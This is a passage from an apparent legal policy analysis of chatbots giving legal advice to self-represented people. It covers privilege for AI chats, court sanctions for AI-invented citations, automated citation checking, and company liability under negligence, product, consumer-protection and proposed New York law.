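A broad privilege could also hide important evidence. In December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of ChatGPT's conversations with the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Owen (2026) reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI had fought to keep them secret in lawsuits by victims, their families and the provincial government. Arizona's bill covers advice that people might seek from therapists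 as well as lawyers, so a company could try to use a similar law to withhold such conversations. Existing exceptions, such as the one for planning a crime, might prevent this, but the bill doesn't mention them.

If the privilege belonged to the user, a tenant could still reveal her own chats to sue over bad advice. But the privilege could keep a user's chats from other people who say the chatbot's advice harmed them, as Nippon Life does in its suit against OpenAI.

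*Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas, 2026) proposes a narrower change that avoids much of this problem. Federal rules give extra protection to a lawyer's opinions and legal theories, but not to those of a person without a lawyer. Vyas would extend that protection to self-represented litigants and include the AI's replies. As a fallback, judges could exclude unfairly prejudicial AI conversations from evidence, though the opponent would already have read them by then.

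Vyas's approach seems the better first step. It builds on a protection that courts already recognize, and it doesn't require treating a chatbot as a lawyer. But it would not protect someone who asks about their rights before expecting a lawsuit. To cover them, lawmakers could create a limited privilege for legal questions and require providers to accept matching duties, such as not training on the conversations and deleting them on request. The contract terms in *Morgan* are a possible model, but they would help most tenants only if companies had to offer them on free accounts.

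## How courts control AI-assisted filings

Anyone who signs a US court filing is responsible for the law it cites, whether or not they have a lawyer and whatever tool they used to write it. Judges have fined self-represented people for citing invented cases and, after repeated warnings, ended their lawsuits. These controls protect the court and the opposing party, but they do little for a person who got bad advice from a chatbot, and they don't apply to the company that made it.

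### The duty behind a signature

In federal civil cases, the duty to check a filing comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By filing a paper, "an attorney or unrepresented party" certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. The signer vouches for this only to the best of their knowledge, but must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances." So someone who believes a chatbot's invented case is real can still break the rule by not looking it up.

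Since *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), federal judges have also read self-represented people's papers generously. If a tenant writes that her landlord threw her out for complaining about the heat, a judge may treat this as a retaliation claim even if she never uses the word "retaliation". Generous reading helps with missing legal labels and clumsy wording, but it can't supply a case that doesn't exist. The Supreme Court said in 1993 that it had never suggested excusing people without lawyers from the ordinary rules of procedure.

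Judges can take a person's lack of legal training into account when they decide what inquiry was reasonable and what penalty fits. Rule 11 limits any penalty to what is enough to deter a repeat, and the judge must first give the person a chance to respond. The rule is harder on people without lawyers in one respect, because a judge may fine them for making a baseless legal argument but may not fine a client whose lawyer made the same argument.

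State courts, which hear most eviction and debt cases, have their own versions of Rule 11. California's also covers people without lawyers. The state also requires its courts to adopt policies on their own use of generative AI, and its bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify citations, according to Demir. Neither measure applies to a tenant representing herself.

### What a judge can do

| Response | What it means for the person who filed |
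|---|---|
| Warning | The case goes on, but a repeat will probably cost more |
| Order to show cause | The person must explain the false citations and say why the judge should not impose a penalty |
| Striking the document | The court ignores it, though the person may be able to file a corrected one |
| Costs or a fine | The person pays the other side's expenses or a penalty to the court |
| Dismissal or default | A plaintiff's case ends, permanently if the dismissal is "with prejudice," or a defendant loses without a trial |
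| Filing limits | The person needs permission to file more papers or new cases |

Striking a filing can hurt a defendant more than a plaintiff. A plaintiff can often refile a struck complaint, but a tenant facing eviction whose answer is struck may be in default and lose her apartment.

### From a warning to the end of a case

Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma who is suing over his removal, received one of the lighter fines. A federal magistrate judge ordered him to pay $500 and warned of a "more severe sanction" next time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. Brownfield asked a district judge to cancel the fine, arguing that precedent entitles self-represented people to more leniency.

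In August 2025, a judge in Michigan noticed errors typical of AI in the citations of Paul Kimmel, whom a tax company was suing. The judge warned him to verify his citations in future, but Kimmel kept submitting misleading filings. In December, the judge ordered him to pay $2,900, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025).

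In *Obi v. Cook County*, a plaintiff in Chicago asked Judge Virginia Kendall to reconsider the dismissal of her complaint. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations* (2026), many of the plaintiff's citations were fictitious, and one argument ran for six single-spaced pages without a paragraph break. Kendall struck the motion for breaking a local rule on filings and fined the plaintiff $5,000 under Rule 11.

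Courts have dismissed other plaintiffs' cases. In December 2025, a federal judge in Ohio dismissed a disability benefits suit, imposed a $1,500 penalty and restricted the plaintiff's future filings. The judge pointed to citations fabricated by AI and the plaintiff's "repeated failure to appear," according to Mealey's *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant* (2025). The dismissal was without prejudice, so the plaintiff could sue again. Law360's *11th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Case For Repeated Errors, Fake Cites* (2026) reports that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a dismissal with prejudice, which bars refiling, in a credit reporting case where the plaintiff repeatedly ignored warnings about AI errors and local rules.

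The harshest of these cases involved other problems besides false citations, such as ignored warnings, missed hearings or oversized filings. A first mistake that someone admits and corrects is therefore unlikely to end a case, but it may lead to a fine.

Judges also limit filings because of their volume. Donald Sauve of Minnesota sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge. After the court dismissed his handwritten complaint, he filed a new one using ChatGPT and Claude, along with 50 other documents. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed that case too and ordered staff to shred anything further from Sauve, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. Requiring permission for new filings would be safer, because someone would still read any valid claim.

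### How lawyers fare

Judges expect more of lawyers, who have the training and tools to check citations, than of people who represent themselves. New York state judges dealt with false citations in at least 13 cases over a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Six of those cases involved self-represented people, and the judges avoided imposing large fines on nonlawyers.

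In other cases the amounts overlap. *Geddes v. Loancare* (2026) summarizes *Tercero v. Sacramento Logistics*, in which a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases, ten that lacked the quoted words and twelve that did not support the point. The court fined the lawyer $1,500, less than a third of what Obi had to pay. But UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that one court fined two or more attorneys $15,000 each, and a federal judge in New York ordered another lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

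Courts also impose non-monetary sanctions on lawyers. The judge in *Tercero* sent the order to the state bar and made the lawyer show it to the client. A federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI and write new procedures for her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a former federal prosecutor received only a public reprimand for fabricated quotations, because he had already suffered professionally.

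Self-represented people have no law license to lose, so judges have fewer options short of a fine or a ruling that damages the case. Ordering these litigants to take a short free class on checking citations, as the Maine judge did with the lawyer, might often do more good than a $500 fine.

### Duties to disclose and duties to verify

Some judges require filers to disclose whether they used AI. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which an Orlando judge entered in a single case that May, applies to everyone who files in the case, lawyer or not. They must certify under penalty of perjury whether they used AI and, if so, how. They must copy the court's wording exactly, and the judge may strike a filing that departs from it.

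The argument for disclosure is that judges can use it to decide which filings to check first. Soliman supports it for self-represented people but admits that courts can hardly verify what people report. Disclosure also burdens honest people most, and some won't know what counts as AI. For example, the Orlando order exempts the traditional use of search engines such as Google, but these now often put an AI-written answer above the results.

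The New York State Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) takes the opposite position, that courts should neither ban AI nor require disclosure, because the duty to be accurate applies however a person writes a filing. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida (2026) had required disclosure on the face of every AI-assisted filing, but in May the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) replaced such local rules with one statewide duty to verify.

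| Rule | Disclose AI use? | What must the signer check? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order in one Orlando case | Yes | Must personally read every case cited |
| Florida state courts | No | Authorities "exist and are accurately cited" |
| New York model rule, where a judge adopts it | No | Nothing in the filing is fabricated or fictitious |
| Texas proposal of June 2026 | No | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |
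| Federal court in Alexandria, Virginia | No | Only what Rule 11 already requires |

All of these controls cover self-represented people. Connecticut's state judges also require them to verify AI-produced citations and evidence, and threaten to end the cases of those who don't, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Judges in Alexandria plan no special orders and will punish false citations case by case, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*.

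Soliman reports that some courts have banned generative AI outright. A ban is the hardest of these rules to enforce, and it takes away a tool that people without lawyers may need in order to write a filing at all.

Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, calls the new verification rules redundant because lawyers should always have read the cases they cite. That is a good argument about lawyers, but many self-represented people don't know that chatbots invent cases. A rule that spells out the duty to check citations could help them if they see it, and more of them would see a sentence next to the signature line than an amended rule.

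Under a literal reading of Florida's rule, a person also breaks it if they check a filing carefully but miss a nonexistent authority. Signers vouch for a filing's merits only to the best of their knowledge, but they promise without qualification that the authorities exist. Magistrate Judge Patricia Barksdale has suggested adding the same words to Rule 11, where the "best of the person's knowledge" condition would apply to them (Barksdale (2026), in *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-21*). Her version is fairer, but the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), published in August, would not change Civil Rule 11.

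The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would require judges to presume good faith and keep any penalty proportionate. Before striking a filing or dismissing a case, judges would have to try lesser penalties or explain why those would not work. The court expected the rule to take effect in October 2026.

### Complying without a paid database

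A self-represented person can meet these duties without Westlaw or Lexis by citing only cases they can read for free. CourtListener has many cases, though not all. Many public law libraries also let visitors use a paid database at no charge, but a tenant with ten court days to respond has to find time to go there.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) points out that carefully checking a draft's citations can catch false ones, but not a defense or controlling decision that the chatbot left out. A reader would have to redo the research to find those omissions.

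New York's model rule also expects users to understand their tool's "capabilities and limitations." Williams finds that most of the evidence they would need, such as error rates for particular legal tasks, doesn't exist. The state's court system considers general-purpose AI unsuitable for legal research and writing, so its staff are not allowed to rely on it for either.

### England, Singapore and Australia

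In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), an early English example, Felicity Harber appealed a tax penalty without a lawyer and gave the tribunal nine earlier decisions that turned out to be invented. She said a friend in a solicitor's office had provided them. The tribunal accepted that she had not known they were false or how to check them. She lost the appeal because she had no reasonable excuse for failing to report the tax, but she received no penalty for the false cases.

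In its June 2025 *Ayinde* ruling, the High Court set out how courts should respond to lawyers who cite false cases, from a public rebuke to contempt proceedings. In one of the two cases before it, a client had done the research with AI, and the court held his solicitor responsible for filing it unchecked. People without lawyers have no solicitor responsible for checking their research. Guidance for English judges recognizes that these litigants can rarely verify a chatbot's answers, and suggests that judges ask what checks they made and remind them that they are responsible for what they submit.

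Singapore's courts issued a guide in 2024 that covers self-represented people as well as lawyers. It allows generative AI and requires no disclosure unless the court asks, but makes users responsible for checking everything they file. In Australia, the rules vary by state. The Supreme Court of New South Wales has barred people from using AI to write affidavits and witness statements since February 2025, because these should contain the witness's own knowledge. They may use it for legal arguments if they verify the citations without relying on AI alone. Victoria's Supreme Court encourages self-represented people to disclose AI use, and Queensland's courts have published a separate guide for nonlawyers.

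The New South Wales distinction between legal arguments and sworn evidence would be useful in the United States. A case invented by AI wastes the court's time when a tenant cites it, but an invented detail in her sworn statement can destroy her credibility as a witness.

### Why fines are a weak form of oversight

Sanctions give people a reason to check their filings, and they let a judge compensate an opponent who had to search for nonexistent cases. But the penalty comes after the opponent and the court have done that work. It falls on the person who signed the filing, even if someone else caused the error. Soliman notes that a self-represented man in a Missouri appeal had to pay $10,000 over fake citations. The man said an online consultant had written the brief.

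Fines also can't deter people who don't know they are taking a risk, and larger fines may stop people from filing instead of getting them to check their citations. Suppose a motion is worth an average of $80 to the person filing it, after the effort of writing it, and checking the citations would take $100 worth of time. If an unchecked motion carries a 5 percent chance of a $1,000 fine, the expected fine is $50, so filing without checking leaves the person $30 ahead. Checking would leave them $20 behind however large the fine, so a large enough fine would give them reason not to file at all.

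If the court doubles the fine, the person loses money by filing whether or not they check the motion, so they file nothing. But if a free tool cuts the cost of checking to $10, a person who checks comes out $70 ahead even at the old fine, and the court gets an accurate motion.

Enforcement is uneven too, because it depends on someone noticing the false citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a California appeals court refused to order a lawyer who had filed fabricated citations to pay the other side, partly because the other side had not reported them. A landlord's lawyer can look up a tenant's citations in minutes, but a tenant is much less likely to catch a false one in the landlord's papers.

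### Checking before the judge reads it

Automatic checking could help both sides. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI systems to find them. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84 percent of the errors, including 95 percent of the false quotations but only 53 percent of the wrong page numbers. Its F1 score, which also counts false alarms, was 55 percent, implying that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Newer models probably do better.

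Cost is a small obstacle to checking a chatbot's answers. Demir tested "decision models," which choose among fixed options and give a confidence level for their choice. One was as accurate as the best chatbot model in the test and cost a little over a cent per 1,000 questions. Accepting the chatbot model's answer only when a decision model chose the same one cut its wrong citations in half. The test used multiple-choice questions, so the gain may be smaller on real filings.

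A court could run such a check when a filing arrives and send the person a list of citations it couldn't find, with a few days to correct them. The accuracy of that list depends heavily on how complete the database is. Suppose 1,000 filings contain 10,000 citations, of which 100 are false, and the software catches 95 of those. If the database lacks 10 percent of the real cases, the software also flags 990 real citations, and more than nine in ten flags are wrong. If it lacks only 0.5 percent, the software flags about 50 real citations, and about a third of flags are wrong.

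Courts already pay for research databases, so they can run this check more easily than a tenant can. To stay neutral, they should also check lawyers' filings, and they should treat a flag as a request for correction rather than proof of misconduct.

Court staff can also help before anything is filed. According to Thomson Reuters Institute, Stacey Marz, the Alaska court's director, wants courts to assume that a flawed filing is a person's best effort, and to correct it rather than punish the person. Her team dropped a plan to sort AI uses into red, yellow and green for the public and trained staff instead, because a use that is safe in one case could be risky in another.

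Better forms could make many citations unnecessary. A standard federal complaint form already tells people to describe what happened and not to make legal arguments, and California's eviction answer lets tenants check boxes for common defenses. Courts could use similar forms for routine motions, such as a request to cancel a default judgment, and ask when the person learned of the case and why they didn't respond. Appeals are harder to put on a form because the person usually has to explain what the judge got wrong and cite the law that shows it.

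## Who pays when the advice is wrong

If a tenant loses her apartment because of a chatbot's mistake, she can sue the company that runs the chatbot. No reported US ruling seems to have made an AI company compensate a user for wrong legal advice. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* won't settle whether users can win compensation, because the user's opponent brought the suit. The right to sue a careless lawyer is well established, though a client's claim often fails when the original case was weak.

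### What a client and a user must prove

Both have to show that the adviser owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss.

A lawyer can take on that duty in a single conversation. In *Togstad v. Vesely*, Joan Togstad had one free meeting with a Minneapolis lawyer to ask about suing over medical treatment that had left her husband partly paralyzed. The lawyer said he didn't think they had a case and didn't mention the two-year deadline for suing, which then passed. In 1980, the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict of about $650,000 against him and his firm. Someone could easily have nearly the same conversation with a chatbot.

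| What the person must prove | Against a lawyer | Against an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Usually clear once the lawyer gives advice | Unsettled |
| Breach | A reasonably careful lawyer would have done better | Probably that the company was careless in how it designed, tested or described the chatbot |
| Causation | The case would have gone better with the right advice | The same, and that the user relied on the answer |
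| Loss | What the lost case was worth | The same, unless the terms of service cap it |

A lawyer who miscounts a deadline has almost certainly breached the duty of care. A wrong deadline from a chatbot doesn't prove that the company was careless, because every model makes some mistakes. The user would need evidence that a careful company would have prevented this one, for example by counting the days with ordinary software. But the user does have a written record of the advice, whereas Togstad and her lawyer disagreed in court about what he had told her.

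An AI company's terms of service may limit what a user can recover when the advice is wrong. The American Bar Association's model ethics rules forbid lawyers to limit their malpractice liability in advance unless the client has another lawyer for that agreement. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 sent most disputes to private arbitration and capped the company's liability at $100 or what the user had paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was more. Under that cap, someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 for a lost $10,000 claim. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such caps, especially for serious misconduct.

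A lawyer's client in California also has a better chance of getting a default judgment canceled. The judge generally must cancel it if the lawyer swears that the lawyer's own mistake caused it. A tenant who relied on a chatbot can only ask the judge to excuse her own mistake, and the judge may refuse.

### The case within a case

Someone who lost a lawsuit because of bad advice and sues over it has to show how the original lawsuit would have ended with good advice. The court hearing the second lawsuit in effect tries the first one, which lawyers call the "case within a case."

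Suppose a worker has a $10,000 wage claim with a 40 percent chance of success. A chatbot gives the worker the wrong deadline, and the worker files too late. Under the all-or-nothing rule that most US courts use for legal malpractice, the worker must show that the claim would more likely than not have succeeded, and so gets nothing. Under a loss-of-chance rule, which English courts often apply to solicitors' mistakes, the worker gets 40 percent of the claim's value, or $4,000.

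| Chance that the original claim would have succeeded | All-or-nothing | Loss of chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0 | $4,000 |
| 60% | $10,000 | $6,000 |

If the same mistake ruined 100 claims like the worker's, about 40 would have succeeded without it, a loss of $400,000. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the company would pay nothing. If each claim had instead had a 60 percent chance of success, the company would pay $1 million for a loss of $600,000. The rule is therefore too harsh on advisers whose clients had strong cases and too lenient on those whose clients had weak ones.

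Basing compensation on the chance of winning is bad for self-represented people, who usually have a lower chance than they would with a lawyer. The company that provides the AI system can argue that the lower chance is the right one to use, since the person would have been without a lawyer either way.

Even under the loss-of-chance rule, few lawyers would take the worker's case. If the worker has a 50 percent chance of proving duty and breach, a $4,000 award is worth $2,000 on average, and a lawyer working for a third of the winnings could expect about $667. A group lawsuit could spread the cost over many users, but each would have to prove a different case within a case, and arbitration terms often rule out group suits.

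### Negligence and the user's own choices

In a negligence claim, the company can argue that it isn't liable because the user lost only money. Many states make careless people pay for injuries and damaged property but not for purely financial losses, unless the two sides had a special relationship, such as lawyer and client.

*Biakanja v. Irving* (1958) is a helpful precedent for users in California. A notary public with no law license prepared a will and failed to get it properly witnessed, so the intended heir received one-eighth of the estate instead of all of it. The California Supreme Court held the notary liable even though the heir had never been his customer, partly because the will was meant to benefit the heir and the harm was easy to foresee. A tenant who got a wrong deadline from an AI system could argue that the harm was just as foreseeable. The company that provides the system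 would answer that the notary knowingly worked on one person's will, while nobody at the company knew about the tenant.

The company can also blame the user for leaving out facts, ignoring a warning or not checking the answer. In many states the user's fault reduces the award, so a worker who was half at fault would get $2,000 instead of $4,000. The argument is weaker when the user left out something the chatbot should have asked about, just as a lawyer who never asked a tenant how she got her papers could hardly blame her for not bringing it up.

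Breaking a licensing law may not be enough to prove negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports on suits in San Francisco, mostly over deaths. In several of them, the plaintiffs argue that breaking a law is proof of negligence. But in 1926, in a case about an unlicensed chiropractor, New York's highest court held that practicing without a license doesn't show that the treatment was unskilled. The legislature later changed this rule for medicine. Even if breaking a licensing law did prove negligence, a chatbot that practiced law without a license but gave the right deadline would have caused no loss.

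### Whether legal advice is a product

Under product liability law, a user might not have to prove that the company was careless, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. But this law generally covers products, not services. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in court filings, according to the National Law Review. In October 2026, OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

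The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let product liability claims in the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The case settled before trial, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

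That distinction is a problem for someone who got bad legal advice, because the defect is usually in what the chatbot wrote. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the book's contents were not a product, but said aeronautical charts were different. Other courts had treated charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A deadline calculator looks more like a chart, while a discussion of a tenant's defenses looks more like a book. A user might have a stronger claim if it blamed a design choice, such as letting the chatbot give deadlines without asking where the user lives.

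Product liability usually doesn't cover purely financial losses, including in Europe. A directive that EU countries must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, not the loss of a lawsuit.

Suits over medical advice may be the first to test whether bad advice can make a chatbot defective. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule ChatGPT allegedly designed to reduce her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license. Because both suits involve physical harm, a win for these plaintiffs would only partly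 help someone who lost an apartment because of bad legal advice.

### Misrepresentation and disclaimers

A company can be liable for carelessly giving someone false information if the person reasonably relied on it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Customers had good reason to trust Air Canada about its own prices. OpenAI doesn't set California's eviction deadlines, so a tenant who relied on its chatbot for them might have more trouble showing that the reliance was reasonable. US courts also often limit this kind of claim to information given for business transactions, which might exclude a tenant.

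Disclaimers are a strong defense because they make it less reasonable to rely on the answer. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist, given ChatGPT's warnings and his own doubts, could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact. The journalist also quickly found out that the claim was false. A tenant who believed a wrong deadline and acted on it would have a better argument.

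In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss a similar suit against Google, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing over false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes, and had complained to Google several times since 2023. His complaints matter for legal advice because a company that leaves a reported mistake uncorrected is in a worse position than one that never knew. But Delaware requires very little of a plaintiff at this stage. Google also agreed to assume, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on that.

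A general warning should count for less if the company also invites people to rely on the answers. If an advertisement calls a chatbot a lawyer, a court could hardly ignore it just because the small print says the chatbot is not one.

### Free speech and platform immunity

AI companies may also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. Conway was not convinced in the Character.AI case, writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech," according to Futurism. The issue has come up again in the Florida State suits, where a widow argues that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

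A free-speech defense looks weak against a claim over advice to one person, even if the AI's answers are speech. A lawyer's advice is speech too, and clients still win malpractice suits. The Supreme Court said in 2018 that such suits fall within the states' traditional power to regulate professionals. General statements about the law, like those in a self-help book, have a much stronger case for protection.

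Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for content that someone else provided. It would probably protect a forum where a stranger posts the wrong deadline. The law professor Eugene Volokh and a colleague argue that it doesn't cover a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot composes them itself (Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026)). Google did not cite Section 230 in any of its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit. A company could still try that defense when its chatbot only quotes a website.

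### The "robot lawyer"

Consumer protection law avoids many of these problems, because a government agency can act against misleading claims without retrying each customer's case. In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission took such action against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer."

According to the FTC (2025), DoNotPay had not tested whether its service wrote documents and gave advice as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features. In letters to people who commented on the case, the FTC explained that it had also challenged DoNotPay's narrower claims that it could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the owner's email address, and that a general subscription included certain features that were not part of it.

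DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC's commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify everyone who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence.

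The FTC's order against DoNotPay makes it risky for a company to compare its chatbot with a lawyer without testing it. But a company can comply by dropping the comparison, and then the order doesn't require it to test anything. The FTC objected to the lack of evidence for the comparison and did not have to show how often the advice was wrong. A company that makes no promises about its chatbot would not violate an order like this one if the chatbot gave a tenant the wrong deadline. DoNotPay's customers also couldn't have brought the case, since only the FTC can enforce the federal law it used.

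State consumer protection laws are broader, and many let customers sue. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under these laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The states coordinated and share lawyers, but they filed separately (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so the courts could reach different results. A company's best defense to such a claim is usually that it told users plainly what its product could not do.

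### New York's bill on chatbots and licensed professions

The original version of New York's bill S7263, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have solved many of the legal problems users face when they sue over wrong advice. It barred chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be illegal for an unlicensed person to give in law, medicine, engineering and other professions. Users could have sued for their actual losses, and telling them they were talking to a chatbot would not have protected the company. Users would still have had to prove the "case within a case", meaning that correct advice would have gotten them a better result in their original legal matter.

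A technology committee of the New York State Bar Association supported the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026). The sponsor argued in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026) that the rules for a person who pretends to be a doctor should also apply to a chatbot that invents a medical license. Critics said the text went much further. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) called it vague and said courts would have to guess where information ends and illegal practice begins. The critics were right about the wording, which would have covered a chatbot that correctly told a tenant to raise a defense and never claimed to be a lawyer.

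In May 2026, the New York State Senate amended the bill so that it now bars companies from "knowingly" letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. The amendment also removed users' right to sue, so only the attorney general can enforce the bill, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

| What happens | Original bill | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline but never claims to be a lawyer | She could probably sue for her loss | Probably not covered |
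| A chatbot claims to be a lawyer and gives the right deadline | Covered, but she has no loss to claim | The attorney general could seek penalties |
| A user tricks a chatbot into posing as a lawyer | No exception | The company is not liable |
| A court's own self-help chatbot gives legal advice | Covered, because the bill named government entities | The definition no longer names them |

The amendment removed the threat to useful advice, but also nearly all the help for people harmed by bad advice. The bill's title still includes "liability for damages." A judge could order "other remedies," which might include refunds or compensation, but only if the attorney general sued first. Both versions exempt developers that only license their technology to another company. OpenAI would be responsible for ChatGPT, but if a small company built an eviction tool on OpenAI's model, the liability would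 fall on the small company.

The bill did not pass. LegiScan's *NY S07263* records that the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5, and the legislature adjourned for the year that month, according to Newsday (2026). A new legislature takes office in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

The law firm Dechert thought the original bill could expose some companies to more liability than similar laws elsewhere, because it covered so many professions and let users sue directly. Most of the laws elsewhere concern health. Since January 2026, California has barred AI systems from implying that they are licensed health professionals, and Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, with fines of up to $10,000.

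### Whether liability would drive helpful chatbots away

Liability can compensate people harmed by wrong advice and give companies a reason to prevent mistakes. But an AI company earns only a small part of what good advice is worth to the people who use it, so if it had to pay for all the harm from its wrong advice, it might stop answering legal questions. People who can't afford a lawyer would lose the most.

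Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 legal conversations and its operator earns $2 from each. The advice costs 100 users $2,000 each and is worth $100 to each of the others. A safety check that costs 50 cents per conversation would prevent half of these losses.

| Rule | What the company does | Company's profit | Users' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Skips the check | $20,000 | $790,000 |
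| Pays for all harm | Stops giving legal advice | $0 | $0 |
| Pays only for harm that the check would have prevented | Adds the check | $15,000 | $895,000 |

The third rule, which resembles negligence, works best here. Under the second rule, the company would lose $85,000 even with the check. It could instead raise its price to about $10.50 per conversation. Many users would still gain more than they paid, but some of the poorest would probably stop asking for advice.

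These figures assume that every harmed user sues and wins. If only 2 in 100 did, even a company responsible for all harm would pay only $4,000 without the check. It would keep answering questions but skip the check, which costs $5,000 and would save it only $2,000. Low claim rates make companies less likely to withdraw, but they also make private lawsuits a poor way to improve the advice. This is a good reason to let a regulator require the check directly.

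Small companies are more likely than large ones to withdraw, as ODR.com did from one state. A large company may instead respond to liability by making its answers vaguer. Telling every tenant to consult a lawyer is safe for the company, but it is nearly useless to tenants who can't find one.

### Insurance, compensation funds and a duty to report

Insurance matters most for small providers, which may not be able to pay a judgment. Oregon and Idaho require lawyers in private practice to carry it, and states could require the same of purpose-built legal tools. An insurer would also have a reason to demand testing before setting a price. But a headline in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) suggests that insurers are increasingly interested in excluding AI risks from their policies. In 2025, the startup Armilla began offering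 specialized coverage through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. That policy might not cover a chatbot that had used the wrong deadline from the start, because its performance would not have declined.

A compensation fund could help people whose losses are too small to sue over. Every US state has a fund, paid for mostly by lawyers, that reimburses clients whose lawyers stole from them, but these funds generally don't cover careless advice. A fund for chatbot users could pay fixed amounts for errors that are easy to verify, such as a wrong deadline in a saved conversation, without determining who would have won the original case. If five of the 100 harmed users in the example applied and received $1,000 each, the cost would be 50 cents per conversation, compared with $20 if all 100 were paid in full. Some payments would go to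 people who would have lost anyway, but retrying every case would cost more than most of the claims are worth.

Neither insurance nor a fund helps someone who never learns that the advice was wrong. The American Bar Association said in 2018 that a lawyer must tell a current client about a serious mistake the lawyer has made. AI companies could have a similar duty. If a company found that its chatbot had been giving California tenants the old five-day deadline, it could search recent conversations automatically and alert the users who got that answer.

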